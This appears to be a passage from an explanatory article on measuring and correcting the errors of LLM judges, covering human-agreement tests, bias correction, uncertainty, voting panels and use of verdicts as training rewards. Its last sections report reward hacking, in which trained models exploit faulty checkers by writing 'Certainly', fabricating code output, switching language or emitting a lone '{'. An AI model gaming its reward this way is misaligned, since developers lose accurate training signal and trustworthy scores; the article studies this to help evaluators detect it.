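Each comparison should be between the judge and one person. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), three people rated each of 198 responses, and the judge agreed with their average rating better than the raters agreed with each other. The paper attributes this to averaging, which removes some of each person's random error and so makes the judge look better than it would against any one of them.

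In *Judge's Verdict* (October 2025), Han and colleagues turned the comparison into a formal test of 54 judges. Four models answered questions from six datasets that included reading comprehension, technical support and company documents. Three annotators scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 against its reference. To qualify, annotators had to reach 80% accuracy in a trial of 350 tasks.

A judge had to pass two tests. Its scores first had to correlate at 0.80 or higher with the average human score, and 36 judges managed this. Correlation isn't enough by itself, since a judge that always scores 0.3 too low can still correlate perfectly. The second test uses the judge's average kappa with the three people:

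z = (κ_judge − μ_human) / σ_human

Here μ_human and σ_human are the mean and standard deviation of the kappas between pairs of people. A z between −1 and 1 means the judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. Of the 36 judges, 23 fell in this range and four scored above it. The study can't show whether those four are more reliable than a single annotator or miss subtleties over which people reasonably differ.

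The z-score is a little unreliable because it uses a standard deviation calculated from only three numbers, and the published values don't quite fit the formula. The human figures should be the same for every judge, so judges with equal kappas should get equal z-scores. Yet GPT-4o has a kappa of 0.728 and a z-score of −1.55, while Llama 3.1 8B has a kappa of 0.730 and a z-score of −2.73. Han and colleagues say that the human figures vary with the judge in the group, but their formula uses only agreement between people. The two kappas are easier to interpret than the z-score.

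Often, different people have labeled different parts of a dataset. *AltRA-Test* (2026) offers a test for this situation. The test allows the judge a larger margin when people disagree more, so a bad judge might pass on a very subjective task. In simulations, however, a judge that labeled at random never passed when agreement among the people was between 0.1 and 0.2.

### Correcting the score

Once the evaluator knows the judge's sensitivity s and specificity t, simple algebra gives an estimate of a model's true accuracy θ. The share of answers that the judge accepts, a, has two parts, the correct answers it accepts and the wrong answers it accepts:

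a = sθ + (1 − t)(1 − θ)

Collecting the terms in θ gives

a = (s + t − 1)θ + (1 − t)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (a + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper on screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges.

Suppose the judge in the confusion table accepts 70% of 1,000 new answers. Then

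θ = (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.65 / 0.85 = 0.765

The corrected accuracy is 76.5%, and counting the answers gives the same result. If 765 of the 1,000 answers are correct, the judge accepts 90% of them, about 688, and 5% of the 235 wrong ones, about 12, for a total of about 700.

The size and direction of the error depend on the accuracy of the model being graded. This judge's raw score is right only when that model's true accuracy is 33%. It is too high for weaker models and too low for stronger ones.

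The formula works if the judge accepts the same share of correct answers, and the same share of wrong ones, in the labeled set as in the new set. The two sets can differ in accuracy, as in the example, where 60% of the labeled answers and 76.5% of the new ones were correct.

Other corrections need the labeled sample to be more like the answers under test. For example, people accepted 60% of the answers in the labeled sample and the judge accepted 56%, so one could add the four-point difference to the raw score. The result, 74%, is too low here because the new answers include more correct ones for the judge to wrongly reject. But when the sample is drawn at random from the answers under test, methods of this kind can give more precise results. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares several of them with the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

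### When the judge treats models differently

The correction can fail if the judge makes more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's. Suppose models A and B are equally accurate, but B formats its answers oddly, so the judge accepts only 75% of its correct ones. Model C formats its answers like A but is less accurate than both A and B. The judge's specificity is 95% for all three models.

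| Model | True accuracy | Sensitivity | Raw score | Corrected with A's error rates | Corrected with its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76.5% | 0.90 | 70.0% | 76.5% | 76.5% |
| B | 76.5% | 0.75 | 58.5% | 63.0% | 76.5% |
| C | 70.0% | 0.90 | 64.5% | 70.0% | 70.0% |

The raw scores rank C above B, although B is more accurate. Using A's error rates for every model doesn't help. If two models share the same s and t, the difference between their corrected scores is

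θ₁ − θ₂ = (a₁ − a₂) / (s + t − 1)

The shared correction widens the gap between the models' scores but doesn't change their order, as long as s + t is greater than 1. B can move back above C only if each model's score is corrected with its own error rates.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to MMLU-Pro questions. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's for the judge Mistral Large, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

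| Method | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++ | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the raw verdicts placed it well behind, and the shared correction widened the gap. Using separate error rates avoided this confident mistake, but the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ starts with people's labels for the model in question, then uses the judge's verdicts on the remaining answers to adjust the estimate, with only a small adjustment if the judge is unreliable. It correctly placed Gemma ahead but overstated the difference.

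The cause was a very weak judge. Fiedler measures a judge's quality by s + t − 1, known as Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong answers equally often. On the biology questions, Mistral Large's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. The judge in the invented example has a J of 0.85, which makes the correction much more stable.

Raw agreement can be high even when J is low, as with the earlier example of a judge that accepts every answer. Fiedler recommends reporting each model's J, and the difference in J between models, before applying one correction to all of them. Even a small difference in J is a reason for caution if the models' scores are nearly tied. In mathematics, the data were compatible with both models having the same J, yet the shared correction still produced a confident difference in scores where there was almost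 none.

### How much uncertainty the labels add

The corrected score is uncertain because the evaluator has judged only some of the possible answers, and because people have labeled even fewer. Lee, Zeng and colleagues give the approximate variance of the estimate:

Var(θ) = [a(1 − a)/n + (1 − θ)² t(1 − t)/m₀ + θ² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + t − 1)²

Here n is the number of answers the judge graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and correct answers in the labeled sample. The three terms reflect uncertainty about the acceptance rate, the specificity and the sensitivity.

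With 1,000 judged answers and the 200 labels above, the standard error of the corrected score is 3.1 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about 76.5% ± 6. An interval based only on the raw score would be 70% ± 3, which is narrower but doesn't include the corrected estimate.

Judging more answers helps only up to a point, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) notes. Judging an unlimited number would reduce the margin only from 6 points to 5, because the uncertainty from the labels would remain. Nearly two-thirds of the variance in the example comes from the estimate of sensitivity, so labeling more correct answers would help most. Lee, Zeng and colleagues derive a rule that gives a split of about 153 correct and 47 wrong answers instead of 120 and 80, which would reduce the margin to 5.7 points. An evaluator can't know in advance which answers are correct, but could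 get closer to this split by taking more of the sample from strong models, if the judge's error rates are similar across models.

Using a judge doesn't always reduce the uncertainty. If people graded 200 random answers from the new set without a judge, the margin would be 5.9 points, slightly smaller than the 6.0 from 200 labels and 1,000 verdicts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues calculate when a judge helps, assuming that it can grade unlimited answers and that its sensitivity and specificity are equal. Both must be above about 85%. If both are 90%, the judge helps only when the tested model's true accuracy is between about 17% and 83%.

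None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two responses, met the condition. Judges are more likely to meet it when matching answers to a reference, which is an easier task. A judge is also more worthwhile when the same labeled sample can be used for many models, but this requires the judge's error rates to be similar for all of them.

### Sending uncertain answers to people

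People can also improve the results by grading the answers the judge is least certain about. In the study of students' science answers described earlier, Deng and colleagues left an answer to people if too few of the judge's ten runs agreed. They plotted accuracy against the share of answers the judge still graded, and called the plot a trust curve.

With two labels, moving from the loosest threshold to the strictest would send 126 more of every 1,000 answers to people and reduce the judge's mistakes by about 60. The judge would therefore have got almost half of those extra answers wrong, about twice the share it would get wrong in a random selection.

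That is a reasonable use of people's time, but the judge would still get about 160 of the remaining answers wrong, mostly through errors it makes consistently. With five labels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.3% to 64.1%, and people would have had to grade 46% of the answers.

An evaluator who uses this method has to remeasure the judge's sensitivity and specificity on the answers it still grades, because those are easier than the full set. The final score combines the corrected count for those answers with people's verdicts on the rest.

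### Why more judges help less than expected

Another common approach is to let several judges vote. If they made their mistakes independently, a majority of nine fairly accurate judges would almost always be right. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested voting with nine models from seven families, all released in 2024 or 2025. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. 100 people had already labeled each pair, and Kohli used their majority choice as the right answer.

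The judges often made the same mistakes. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, they are worth about as many independent votes as

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Five judges were already equivalent to 1.96, and adding more similar judges could not raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

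Kohli repeated the test on three other datasets. RewardBench, the last in the table, asks which of two responses is better.

| Dataset | Accuracy of the nine-judge majority | Accuracy of the best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The comparison slightly favors the single judge, because Kohli identified the best one from the same results. Still, an evaluator with a labeled sample can choose a judge in much the same way. Without a labeled sample, a panel is safer than a judge picked at random, because it reduces the effect of any one judge's unusual errors.

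Using models from different companies didn't stop the judges from making similar errors. Each of the three pairs with the most similar errors combined models from different families. Asking the judges to reason first made their errors more alike. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten open-weight judges, which together provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges.

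These tasks had no reference answers, and people often disagreed about them. Judges that compare answers with a reference should make fewer mistakes, but they could still make some of the same ones, for example by disregarding the same surprising reference answer.

Unanimity is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. All nine of Kohli's judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with the 0.02% expected from independent judges. When at least one judge disagreed, the majority was wrong 37% of the time. Disagreement can help decide which answers people should check, although here they would have had to check 68% of them.

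### When verdicts become training rewards

Developers also use verdicts to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to a question and a judge or program checks each one. Training then makes responses like the accepted ones more likely. The judge's errors can therefore change the model's score and what the model learns.

In *Checking the Checkers*, their October 2026 survey, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors are unrelated to anything in the response except whether it is correct. Let r be 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is then

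(1 − t) + (s + t − 1)r

Training compares responses to the same question, so the constant 1 − t cancels out, leaving the true signal multiplied by J. If all the errors of the judge in the example were random, they would weaken the signal by 15%, and the model would learn more slowly. (Many training methods also divide by the spread of the rewards, which changes how much the signal weakens.) If J were 0, the model would learn nothing, and if J were negative, it would learn to give wrong answers.

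Some models can tolerate a good deal of random error in their training rewards. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with accurate rewards. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed. Other studies found that inaccurate rewards led to lower final scores when training time was limited.

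Errors that a model can learn to trigger are more dangerous. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two small models to add and subtract decimals, a task where a program can compute the exact answer. They then added specific faults to the checker.

| Fault added to the checker | What happened in training |
|---|---|
| Randomly reverses some rewards | Mostly slower learning |
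| Rejects correct answers in a common format | The model learned to avoid the format, then caught up |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Improvement stopped early |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | Improvement stopped early |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | Accuracy fell almost to zero |

The two words had different effects because the models learned a different behavior along with each. After writing "Certainly", a model usually continued with sound arithmetic, but to use "python", it wrote computer code and made up the output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracy of 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% with an accurate checker.

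The checker's initial error rate didn't predict these results. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the checker accepted by limiting it to one side of the correct answer, either too high or too low. This checker made fewer false acceptances at first, but training went worse, apparently because the rewards pushed the model's answers in one direction.

False rejections were less harmful, even in an extreme test where the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo, the other model, learned to add repetitive English words that caused errors in the language-detection program.

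The faults in this experiment were artificial, but Huang and colleagues saw a model find a real one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems, using several checkers. The model averaged 55.0% on six benchmarks when trained with rules alone, and 57.3% when a small general-purpose model also reviewed the answers the rules rejected.

They then replaced that reviewer with a version they had fine-tuned to check answers, which was more accurate on a fixed test set. After about 450 training steps, however, the rewards rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same responses got worse. The model being trained had learned that the reviewer would accept a single symbol such as "{" or a long string of nonsense. The best result with this reviewer was 55.6%, barely above the result with the rules alone. With one of the xVerify models, which give only a verdict, the rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's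 assessment throughout training.

A labeled sample from before training is therefore not enough. Developers should have people or a different, stronger judge grade new samples as training continues, and check whether rewards rise faster than those grades. They can also use a more accurate checker for some training steps. Egashira and colleagues found that using a perfect checker on one step in ten was mostly enough when improvement had only stalled, but that preventing a collapse required using it on one step in two.

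### What to report about the judge

A report should give readers enough information to judge the score and repeat the measurement. This list draws on recommendations by Fiedler and by Gupta and Joshi, and uses the invented example where it applies.

| What to state | Example or detail |
|---|---|
| The standard | What counts as correct, where the references came from and who checked them |
| The judge | Exact model version, full prompt, settings, and any program that extracts answers or reads verdicts |
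| The labeled sample | 200 answers drawn at random from each model's responses, none of them used to revise the prompt |
| The people | Two graders who didn't see the verdicts, their kappa with each other, and how they settled disagreements |
| The judge's errors | Accepted 108 of 120 correct answers and 4 of 80 wrong ones, with separate counts for each model and answer type |
| The score | 70.0% before correction and 76.5% after |
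| The correction | Rogan–Gladen, and whether the models share error rates |
| The uncertainty | ± 6 percentage points, including uncertainty from both the judged answers and the labels |
| Exceptions | The number of unreadable verdicts and of answers sent to people |
| Use in training | Both error rates on the model's own responses at the start and end of training, and an independent score beside the reward |

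If J is low or differs clearly between models, Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim instead of choosing the estimate that looks best. In the biology test, for example, a fair report would have given both models' scores and stated that the judge was too unreliable to rank them.
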